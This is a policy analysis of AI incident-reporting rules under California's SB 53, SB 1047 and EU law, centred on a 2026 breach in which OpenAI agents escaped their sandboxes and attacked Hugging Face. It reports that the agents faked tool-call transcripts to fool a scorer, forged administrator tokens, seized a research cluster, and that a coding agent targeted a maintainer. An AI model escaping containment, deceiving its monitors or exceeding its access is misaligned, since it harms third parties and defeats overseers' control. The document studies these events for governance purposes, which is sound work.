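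The incident falls outside the loss-of-control category only because no one was injured. "Loss of control" is undefined, but it's hard to see what it would mean if it did not cover agents that left their sandboxes and attacked another company, without OpenAI realising until a week after the attack had ended. If a hospital had depended on one of the affected servers and a single patient had been hurt as a result, OpenAI would have had to report the incident, even if the agents had behaved in exactly the same way.

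### The deception category, element by element

That leaves the fourth category, which requires no injury. For the breach to qualify, all of the following must be true:

1. A frontier model used deceptive techniques against its developer.
2. It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
4. The way it happened demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

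Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined this category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, soon after OpenAI's disclosure. They concluded that the breach might meet some of the elements but that it was far from clear whether it met all of them. On deception, they noted that the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and that nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents tried to hide their actions.

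METR partly answered that question in a report a month later. It found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had faked a tool call (an instruction from the model to a computer). The transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to ask the computer to print "REAL" and got back "SPOOFTEST". All the faking METR found was on a small scale, but it could not rule out having missed more elaborate cases.

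It is debatable whether this was deception "against" OpenAI. Wherever METR could see an agent's reasons for tampering, the agent was trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. But OpenAI ran the scorer, and its staff would also read a transcript to find out what an agent had done. The statute contains no explicit requirement that the target be human. The second element is a harder problem, because a scorer grades an agent's work and does not obviously count as a control or as monitoring.

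Forged credentials fit both elements better. On 26 June an agent submitted a forged administrator token to Artifactory, which returned a valid one. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model used a stolen signing key to create new administrator credentials, then took over a research cluster inside OpenAI. A forged credential is deceptive in the ordinary sense, and its purpose is to defeat an access control. So the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which received less attention, may fit the category better than the attack on Hugging Face. A developer could reply that forging tokens is a routine hacking technique. If it counts as deception, many cases in which a model hacks its developer's systems would meet the first two elements, which may be more than the Legislature intended.

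Arnold and Llerena consider the fourth element the most difficult. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far less than the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition of catastrophic risk. Autonomous hacking ability increases the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI models. If every improvement counted, the word "materially" would have no effect.

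OpenAI's response is also evidence that the risk had increased. It called the incident a "warning shot" that showed AI agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model most responsible. A company that does this will struggle to argue that it learned nothing new about the risk. But OpenAI may only have been cautious, and we can't infer from its reaction how likely a catastrophe is.

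Much depends on two questions the statute leaves open. The first is what the increase in risk should be measured against. The breach may show much more risk than OpenAI believed existed in June, but only a little more than a well-informed outsider would have estimated. The second is whether the deception itself must demonstrate the risk or whether the whole episode can. The wording suggests the deception itself must. If so, the faked tool calls are weak evidence, because they were mostly experiments and the attack on Hugging Face did not depend on them. The forged credentials are stronger evidence because they gave agents control of a cluster.

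The category is therefore arguable, as Arnold and Llerena said, though METR's and OpenAI's later reports have somewhat strengthened the case for reporting since July. A developer could in good faith decline to report, but that would not excuse it if a court disagreed.

The deadline would depend on which event qualified. If it was the breach of Hugging Face, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due on 4 August. If it was the takeover of Artifactory, which responders found evidence of on 5 July, the report was due on 20 July, a day before OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. If the alert on 27 June was enough, the report was due on 12 July, while agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems. New evidence could also make an event reportable later. METR visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. If OpenAI first learned of the faked transcripts on 16 August,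 and the event met the definition only because of them, the report was due on 31 August.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, but their laws were not yet in force. Their "reasonable belief" test would have made little difference, because by late July the main doubt was about what the definition meant, not whether the attack had happened.

### Does the law exclude evaluations?

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is probably wrong, because the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The other three categories have no exception for evaluations. If the agents had injured someone during the same test,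 running a test would not have excused OpenAI from reporting the injury.

ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of software that OpenAI had chosen as a target. Arnold and Llerena write that, as far as they knew, it was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. Its instructions to the agents did not include faking their transcripts or taking over Artifactory.

OpenAI's best argument would be that it had removed safeguards and told the models to defeat security controls, so they did roughly what the test was meant to elicit. But this leaves out whose controls the models were supposed to defeat. If "this behavior" meant any hacking, a developer could avoid the category by running its most dangerous models only in hacking tests. The argument also wouldn't cover the first unauthorised messages and internet access in May, which happened in training runs with ordinary tasks, such as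 filling in a spreadsheet.

OpenAI later asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, including attacks that bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. SB 53 has no category for such attacks, whether or not the model has been released, so the request does not confirm that the current law excludes models in training or evaluation.

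### What the state said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, which reported the statement, does not mention him explaining how he had assessed the fourth category, deception. His conclusion is clearly right for the three categories that require harm. It is defensible for the deception category, but more definite than the evidence allowed. He spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports, so the public did not yet have METR's findings about faked transcripts.

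A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, since none of the four categories would normally apply if criminals stole an AI company's customer records. But it doesn't settle this case, in which the company's own models attacked Hugging Face without a human directing them to.

At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The breach doesn't settle that question, because OpenAI may have classified it correctly. The company did disclose it to the public the day after making the connection.

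### The same breach under EU rules

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act gives a less certain answer than California's harm categories. Nobody died, Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, and the disruption was not irreversible. The remaining grounds are harm to property and infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

The breach could count as serious harm to property because Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. The definition does not say whether property includes computer systems and data, or how much harm counts as serious. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the breach as an AI incident because it directly harmed property. But the entry includes machine-written text and is not an official OECD view, and the OECD's definition of an incident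 does not require serious harm.

The case that the breach infringed rights depends on whose data the agents saw. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer or partner data. If the agents had accessed Europeans' personal data, a regulator could argue that the breach infringed data protection obligations.

Even if the breach was a serious incident, OpenAI might have had no duty to report it. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and its main duties do not yet apply. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, but the Act generally regulates models that a company puts on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack. The case for a duty is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol because it was already on sale. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server and others copied or read private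 data, although these agents lacked the commercial version's safeguards.

The Code of Practice comes closest to covering the breach, because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. If a signatory learned of its model's involvement on 20 July, its first report would be due by 25 July, and it would not need to show an injury, deception or a higher risk of catastrophe. The doubts about unreleased models and the category's legal force would remain. KQED reported that OpenAI had told Bloomberg it was in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them.

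### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He probably has a good case. The bill's final version required developers to tell the Attorney General about an AI safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. It defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in any of several ways. These included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, and the breach fits both descriptions.

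The increase in risk is again uncertain. SB 1047's critical harms were also very large, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks, so a developer could have argued, as it can under SB 53, that this breach was too far from a catastrophe to count. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 did not also require deception. Arnold and Llerena's hardest element would have remained, but the arguments about scorers and forged tokens would not have mattered.

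Some supporters of SB 1047 also claim that it would have helped prevent the breach. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI, for example, told Mission Local that the bill would have allowed the state to start setting up mandatory audits and require more precautions. He may be right, but his argument is about safety duties rather than what developers must report.

### Ten more incidents

One breach can't show how well a trigger works in general, and a law's authors could reasonably have failed to foresee it. Gomez and colleagues tried a wider range of cases. They built a set of eight criteria from AI laws and from reporting rules in other fields, then used it to classify ten incidents. The criteria ask:

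1. whether AI was a cause;
2. whether an existing exclusion applies, such as one for military uses;
3. whether the event needs immediate escalation because it involves help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights or loss of the developer's control;
4. whether the incident shares a root cause with others and should be assessed with them;
5. what kind of harm occurred, and how severe it was;
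6. whether containing it requires international coordination;
7. whether permanent damage in one country affects others;
8. whether a near miss revealed a weakness that other systems share.

An incident is classed as "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if it calls for shared information or support, and "discard" if it needs no international response.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
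| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, an AI agent platform | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI involvement unconfirmed | Discard |
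| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate |
| A pro-Russian network of websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

These results come from the paper's own criteria, which are not law anywhere, so five escalations out of ten do not mean that SB 53 or the EU Act would catch half of all incidents. An event classified as a "discard" may still have been harmful. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents to cover different risks, so the proportions don't represent incidents in general. They acknowledge that other assessors might classify some of the incidents differently.

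Two of the escalations show how much judgement was involved. The researchers escalated the Grok images and the psychological harm on severity after grouping many small harms together. Escalating on severity requires a score of at least 4 on a five-point scale, but the researchers report that neither incident scored above 3 in any single category of harm, and that their method had no way to add scores across categories. The decision to escalate may well be right, but the written criteria do not fully explain it.

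California's four categories would probably give a very different result, because on the facts in the paper, none of the five escalated incidents fits any of them. For example, the hackers who used Claude Code deceived the model, but California's category for deception requires a model to deceive its developer. By contrast, the Hugging Face breach, which the paper does not include, would probably be escalated under the third criterion, as a loss of the developer's control.

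### Four reasons triggers miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that make existing rules miss incidents. The Hugging Face breach is a useful check on these patterns because the analysis covers the law as of April 2026, before the breach.

The paper argues that a report should not wait for harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the dangerous act and its results. The breach fell outside three of California's four categories because they require confirmed harm. For stolen weights, the gap is slightly larger than the paper suggests, because the paper quotes SB 53's broader whistleblower definition.

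Judging each incident alone can miss a larger problem. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but millions together could score 4 or 5. SB 53 has no way to add up such harms, whereas the EU's financial rules require firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. A similar problem arose inside OpenAI, where staff dealt with alerts in May, June and early July separately, although agents were misusing the same service each time.

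Some reporting thresholds are hard to test. Before a developer can tell whether an event infringed EU fundamental-rights obligations, someone has to list them and work out what infringing each one would look like in the developer's data. SB 53's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion are much easier to apply, but they exclude a great deal, including the paper's example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. California's "materially increased catastrophic risk" threshold is as hard to test as the EU's because it gives a developer nothing to measure.

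**The triggers are written for separate events, but some harm is continuous.** OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That harm has no start date and no single incident to report. If its existence alone met the trigger, the trigger would always be met, but otherwise the regulator would never hear about the harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. They acknowledge that their own eight criteria share the laws' flaw, because they were also written for separate events. The Hugging Face breach had a beginning and an end, so it is little help in judging this problem.

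## Choosing who defines a reportable incident

California's definition missed most of what happened in the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI wouldn't necessarily have written a better one. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom published proposals from a panel of four experts. The proposals would have "the state, not companies themselves" set baseline standards for AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also wants developers to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, so California may soon rewrite its definition.

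Five considerations bear on who should define a reportable incident: how well the writer of the definition understands the technology, whether the writer gains from a narrow definition, whether a regulator can compare reports from different companies, whether a company can tell in advance what it must report, and how quickly the wording can change. The table gives a rough assessment of four arrangements, and the rest of the section gives the reasons for it.

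| Arrangement | Technical knowledge | Conflict of interest | Comparability | Legal certainty | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer writes the trigger and classifies events | High | Affects both the wording and the classification | Low | Low, unless a law backs the wording | Weeks |
| Legislature writes it, developer classifies | Depends on who advises legislators | Affects the classification | Fair, if the terms need little judgement | Depends on the wording | Months or years |
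| Agency writes it, developer classifies | Depends on the agency's staff | Affects the classification | Fair, for the same reason | Good once the rule is final | Months in principle, sometimes years |
| Law sets a broad class, regulator classifies | Depends on the agency's staff and the notices | Affects only whether the developer sends a notice | Good, since one office judges every event | Good for the duty to send a notice | Quick for the classification, slow for the class |

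### The case for developer discretion

A developer knows things about its models that no legislator does. For example, SB 53 leaves "loss of control" undefined. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to comply with both SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, describes the risk more usefully, as an inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That description covers models that evade their developer's controls, as the agents in the July breach did.

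But a company can understand its system without knowing what the government needs to hear about. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should depend on which information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. A single developer can't judge this well because it doesn't know what its competitors have seen. Legislators can also borrow a good technical definition from a company without letting the company decide when to change it.

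Another argument for discretion is that fixed wording becomes outdated. SB 53 was less than a year old when the Hugging Face breach fell outside three of its four categories. Wording can also become too broad because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, some events may be less important to report once people understand them well. When Anthropic announced its framework under SB 53, it argued that transparency standards should be flexible and lightweight so that they can adapt as best practices emerge.

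A company can revise its definition of a reportable incident faster than a legislature can, but it can narrow the definition just as fast. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to its framework. The company shows material changes to board committees and publishes them within 30 days, but nobody outside OpenAI has to agree to them. Anthropic made a similar argument for SB 53, writing that a law ensures safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows. According to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, whose criticisms Zvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic has since dropped the unilateral commitments to slow or stop development from its voluntary scaling policy.

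Finally, developers worry that broad duties would flood the regulator with reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that people often confuse incident reporting with information sharing and incident response, which can lead to mechanisms "too broad to be actionable". The warning is reasonable, because companies share information with each other that a regulator may not need. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through the Forum, and a state emergency office would have little use for much of that material. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, says it is unclear how the companies use the agreement.

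How much of a problem a large number of reports would be depends on what each one must contain. Arnold and Llerena suggest using broad categories for brief reports, such as those the American laws now require, and narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. Companies could put less urgent events into periodic summaries. The number of reports a regulator needs also depends on their purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists the policy goal as one of seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. A regulator looking for patterns needs many more reports than one that only sends emergency help.

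The risk of too many reports is a reason to define incidents narrowly. A legislature can do that as easily as a company can, so the risk doesn't justify leaving the definition to companies.

### The case for a statutory definition

Much of the benefit of reporting an incident goes to other people, while the developer that reports it takes on most of the work, bad publicity and legal risk. In the week that Newsom published the panel's proposals, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, Jefferson Public Radio reported. A company that writes its own definition of a reportable incident has reason to leave out the events most likely to get it sued.

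The same conflict affects how a company explains an event. According to Calvin's list, which Zvi reproduces, Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Anthropic may have believed its first explanation. But if a reporting trigger covered misaligned behaviour and excluded configuration errors, the company's own choice of explanation would determine whether it had to report.

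Companies do not always prefer narrow reporting rules. OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach a day after making the connection, and later asked California to cover more events. Even a developer that believes its reputation depends on candour has a reason to want a common legal definition. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, and a common definition would reduce this disadvantage.

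Private definitions are also hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed different wording for legislation. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written in June mainly for the US federal government, keeps SB 53's four categories but would make the theft of model weights reportable even if nobody was hurt. It would also start the 15-day period once a developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. OpenAI's request, made after the Hugging Face breach, concerned models that attack other companies. The breach would easily fit that category, but under Anthropic's wording, whether it was reportable would still depend on the difficult deception category.

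If each company followed only its own proposed definition, comparing the number of reports from each would do little to show which was safer. A regulator could work out which events met each definition if it had enough detail about all of them, including the unreported ones, but it would then have little need for the definitions.

Legislatures can write bad definitions too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses the bill as it stood in July 2025, when its definition was much broader. It covered any unauthorised access to model weights, deception of the developer whether or not it increased catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property". The cost of the clean-up at Hugging Face would probably have made the breach reportable under the last category. The Legislature narrowed all three before passing the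 bill.

Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the July bill. Companies can evidently try to influence a statutory definition, which weakens the claim that legislation removes the conflict of interest. But anyone can compare the July bill with the enacted law and see what changed, whereas a company can narrow an unpublished definition without outsiders finding out.

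Some legislators don't share California's emphasis on harm. According to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report, and three of its four triggers require no harm.

### What the companies' frameworks contain

The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires show some of what companies write when they have discretion.

OpenAI's framework describes three steps before a report. First, OpenAI learns of a potential incident through automated monitoring or from an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then use an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan to assess whether the event "qualifies as an AI safety incident" and how severe it is. Finally, OpenAI analyses whether any law requires a report. The framework describes the plan's definitions as "optimized for operational decision-making" but does not reproduce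 them.

OpenAI says the plan has a broad scope, so its private definition may well cover more than the law does. That would be sensible, because engineers should respond to many events that no government needs to hear about. The danger is that staff might decide an event is not an AI safety incident, and then it may never reach the people who check whether the statute requires a report. An outsider cannot tell how likely this is without seeing the plan.

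A paraphrase can also alter a legal threshold. OpenAI's published framework gives as an example of systemic risk a model that materially contributes to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage. SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so a risk of 30 deaths and 30 serious injuries would exceed the statutory threshold but not the framework's figure. OpenAI introduces the figure with "including", so it is not a complete definition, and the company's lawyers presumably work from the statute. But an engineer who worked from the framework could still misjudge whether a risk meets the legal threshold.

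The framework and SB 53 also differ on unreleased models. OpenAI's risk assessments under the framework cover models it has deployed externally, but cover models it uses internally only "in some cases". SB 53's reporting duty has no such limit. The difference matters because an unreleased model powered most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Still, OpenAI's framework improves on what was public before. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information about a serious-incident reporting framework at OpenAI. OpenAI says it designed the new document to meet legal requirements, so the law is probably part of the reason for the improvement.

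Anthropic publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework under SB 53, and it covers how the company responds to safety incidents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. Zvi reports Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments. If Calvin is right, the framework is weakest on the kind of use that led to the Hugging Face breach.

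Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, addresses severe risks from models' "high-impact capabilities". It centres on Critical Capability Levels, which describe what a model could do. But an incident trigger has to describe something that happened, and a model can cause an incident without reaching any of these levels. The Future of Life Institute found no incident reporting framework in version 3.0, only a conditional aim to inform governments. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current version, calls its new governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

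Several companies have these problems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who has the authority to decide. Unclear authority is a particular problem for incident reports. The framework should specify who decides if an engineer thinks an event is reportable and a manager disagrees.

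### When a company reads its own wording narrowly

Whether a company is legally required to report an event depends on whether a statute also covers it. If OpenAI's staff decide that an event is not an AI safety incident under their internal plan, but it meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, their decision does not protect OpenAI, because an honest mistake does not excuse a missing report.

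Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must comply with the framework it publishes and can face a civil penalty if it doesn't, so what regulators can enforce depends partly on how the developer words its commitments. OpenAI commits to triage, investigate, escalate and remediate potential incidents "as appropriate". The Attorney General would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken that commitment by escalating too little. If another company promised to escalate every unauthorised login within an hour, a single late escalation would be a breach. The law therefore exposes companies to more risk when they make precise commitments, which gives them a reason to write vaguer, less useful frameworks.

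Some events might fall only under a voluntary promise, such as a pledge to tell the government about near misses. A company could interpret such a pledge narrowly without breaking any reporting law. If it told the public that it had kept the pledge, someone might sue it for misleading them, but they would first have to learn about the event.

### One definition, different readings

Even if the company does not write the definition of a reportable incident, the wording may leave the company a lot of discretion. Two American rules from outside AI show how.

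In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it was material. The company itself made that determination and could have gained time by putting it off, so the rule required it to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

American courts, not the company, define "material". They have long held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. That gives companies far more guidance than they have on "materially increased catastrophic risk", which no court has interpreted. Yet two companies could reach different answers about similar attacks, partly because the same loss matters more to investors in a small company than in a large one. This is reasonable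 for securities law, since the rule exists to inform investors. But a safety regulator that borrowed the test would hear less from the largest developers, whose models may be the most dangerous.

California's rules for testing self-driving cars had a different weakness. They required companies to report disengagements, defined as occasions when a car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take over. To apply the second criterion, a company had to judge what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. One company might count every time a nervous driver took the wheel, while another might replay each event in a simulator and count only those that would have ended in a collision. Both could defend their readings, but the first would report far more disengagements even if its cars were equally safe.

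SB 53's deception category has both problems, since it depends on a standard of materiality and on a judgement about a catastrophe that did not occur. Regulators need a single statutory definition to compare companies, but they also need companies to interpret it in the same way. Ensuring that they do is one reason to involve an agency.

### Letting an agency revise the definition

Under agency rulemaking, the legislature sets a general duty to report, and an agency specifies which events trigger it and updates the list. This is meant to provide a common definition that can be revised more quickly. Arnold and Llerena favour a narrow power of this kind so that the scope of reporting stays current and companies know their obligations.

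Developers do not necessarily object to agency rulemaking. Anthropic accepts that it could help keep guidance current, provided that procedural, judicial and structural safeguards prevent "overbroad discretion". It proposes that an agency review at least once a year which companies are covered. That is a more modest power than rewriting the definition of an incident, and the difference is likely to matter when legislators draft the clause. California's law currently gives no agency power over the incident definition, while New York's gives its new office a power that might let it add events.

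Agencies can also be slow. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 left the federal government to define which cyber incidents companies must report. Four years later, the definition was still not settled, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. By contrast, California's Legislature took about two months to turn the July 2025 version of SB 53 into the enacted one. A rule for a handful of frontier developers should take less time than the federal one, which covers many industries and far more companies, but an agency won't necessarily be faster than a legislature.

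The early text of SB 53 contained a partial solution. It let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation but kept the statutory definition in force until the regulation was ready, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained. A legislature could do the same for the definition of an incident. Companies would then have a definition to follow from the first day, and if the agency were late, the statutory definition would still apply, even if imperfect.

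### Letting the regulator classify

Rulemaking changes who defines a reportable incident, but the developer still judges whether an event meets the definition. If developers send short preliminary notices about a broad class of events, an official makes that judgement instead.

Arnold and Llerena describe a chicken-and-egg problem in deciding which incidents must be reported. A developer may need a long investigation to determine whether an event involved deception or showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Reports are supposed to give the government that kind of information, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on already having it. When rapid reporting would interfere with the response to an incident, they suggest a simple notice at first and a fuller report after the event is over or when officials ask for it.

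Suppose a rule had required OpenAI to notify a regulator within 72 hours whenever an agent reached the internet or took over a system without permission. By 8 July, three days before the agents first broke into Hugging Face, the regulator could have received notices of the internet access in late May and the takeover of Artifactory, and perhaps of the 27 June alert. An official reading the notices together might have asked whether the incidents had a common cause.

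The official might also have filed the notices without acting on them. OpenAI's own staff had much better information and did not connect the alerts. The example also assumes that the staff would have recognised that each event belonged to the class, although on 5 July they may not have known that an agent was responsible. A notice system gives the regulator a chance to intervene, but the regulator also needs the expertise to do so.

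Lack of expertise is the main weakness of this arrangement. The Cal OES official who told legislators that the breach fell below California's threshold was in effect classifying it, and he was too definite about the deception category. An office that had to classify every notice would need staff who could read an agent's transcript and question a developer's account of it. Arnold and Llerena expect governments to need more staff and probably some help from outside auditors. Without them, officials would tend to accept the developer's description of each event, so in practice the developer would again be classifying its own incidents.

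The arrangement reduces the developer's conflict of interest, because a company cannot easily dispute whether its agent logged in to somebody else's server. If the company sends no notice and the regulator later learns of the login, the violation is much simpler to prove.

### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains how to implement SB 53 and similar laws. It is named after an approach first set out in the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Under this approach, government trusts frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because the companies hold much of the technical expertise. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims.

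If governments act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Given this dilemma, the Carnegie report presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for better rules later. This is a good argument for giving companies discretion over safety measures, because nobody yet knows what works best and it is useful for companies to try different things. It is less persuasive as an argument for letting them define an incident. If future rules will be based on incident reports, companies that choose what to report will control the evidence available to legislators.

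SB 53 largely avoids this problem by defining incidents in the statute. The Carnegie report does not treat the current law as sufficient, and says California will need to ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government. It also counts how to sort incoming incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since taken jobs with organisations that have a stake in those choices. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of the writing group, is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen, another member, works at Cal OES. Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves and states that each person did the work before changing jobs. Eight days after it was published, Cuéllar was speaking for Anthropic about the governor's proposals, according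 to Jefferson Public Radio.

People who helped design the approach now work for companies subject to it and for an agency that applies it. This doesn't show that the report is biased, and Chen's move may give Cal OES some of the expertise it needs. But the report's case for trusting companies deserves as much scrutiny as if the companies had made it.

For incident reports, the verification part of the approach is also much less developed than the trust part. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to inspect developers' records of events they decided not to report.

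## Drafting the trigger

A legislature, an agency and a company would face the same choices when writing a reporting trigger. Each choice affects which events a regulator hears about and how much the developer has to judge for itself. The World Health Organization (WHO) has already made these choices for disease outbreaks, and the EU's financial regulators have made them for computer failures. An AI law could borrow some of their wording.

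### Confirmed harm or a dangerous event

A trigger that requires confirmed harm produces few reports, though nearly everyone would agree that the injuries and losses it covers are important. It leaves out near misses and any harm the developer doesn't see. Arnold and Llerena add that if companies report only deaths and massive damage, the government will learn little that it and the public don't already know.

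A trigger that doesn't require harm covers more incidents, but the drafter has to say which events are dangerous. If the law covers "any event that could have caused serious harm", the developer must imagine what might have happened and can usually find a reassuring answer. If the law lists particular acts, such as copying a model's weights to an outside computer, the developer only has to check whether the act took place. However, a list misses any dangerous act its author did not foresee.

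WHO's rules combine a list with a set of questions. Under Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, a country must notify WHO of even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild poliovirus, or human influenza of a new subtype. For other diseases, such as cholera and Ebola, and for outbreaks with an unknown cause, health officials must answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
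- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If a country answers yes to at least two of the questions, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It must report the four listed diseases without making this judgement, because nobody disputes that they are serious.

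The questions are harder to apply than the list. Haustein and colleagues (2011), in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, asked national officials to classify ten invented health events and compared their answers with those of an expert panel. About 80% of the officials agreed with the panel on a typical event that it considered notifiable, but only about half agreed on a typical event that it did not. Many officials chose to report when they were in doubt.

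An AI version of the list would need equivalents of WHO's case definitions, which describe what counts as a case of each disease, and of the laboratory tests that confirm cases. A developer's logs could confirm that "the model's weights left the company's network", but they could not confirm "loss of control" until somebody defined which log entries would prove it. The list would also need fallback questions, because regulators have far less experience of AI incidents than doctors have of smallpox. Arnold and Llerena suggest covering information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that reveals a failure of safety or security. These criteria would make reasonable fallback questions, but as the only trigger they would leave almost all of the classification to the developer, which would have to judge, for example, whether information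 was unexpected.

### Numbers or descriptive words

With a numerical threshold, a company knows in advance what it must report, and two companies with the same facts should reach the same answer. But the threshold excludes every incident below it, and SB 53's excludes nearly all incidents. Descriptive words such as "serious" can cover harm that nobody thought to count, but each company then decides what the words mean.

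The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) uses both. It requires financial firms to report "major" computer incidents, and a delegated regulation explains when an incident is major. The incident must affect a critical service and normally has to meet at least two of these six criteria:

| Criterion | Examples of what meets it |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients |
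| Reputation | Media coverage or repeated complaints |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or over two hours' downtime in a service that supports a critical function |
| Geography | Effects in at least two EU member states |
| Data | Losses that damage the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

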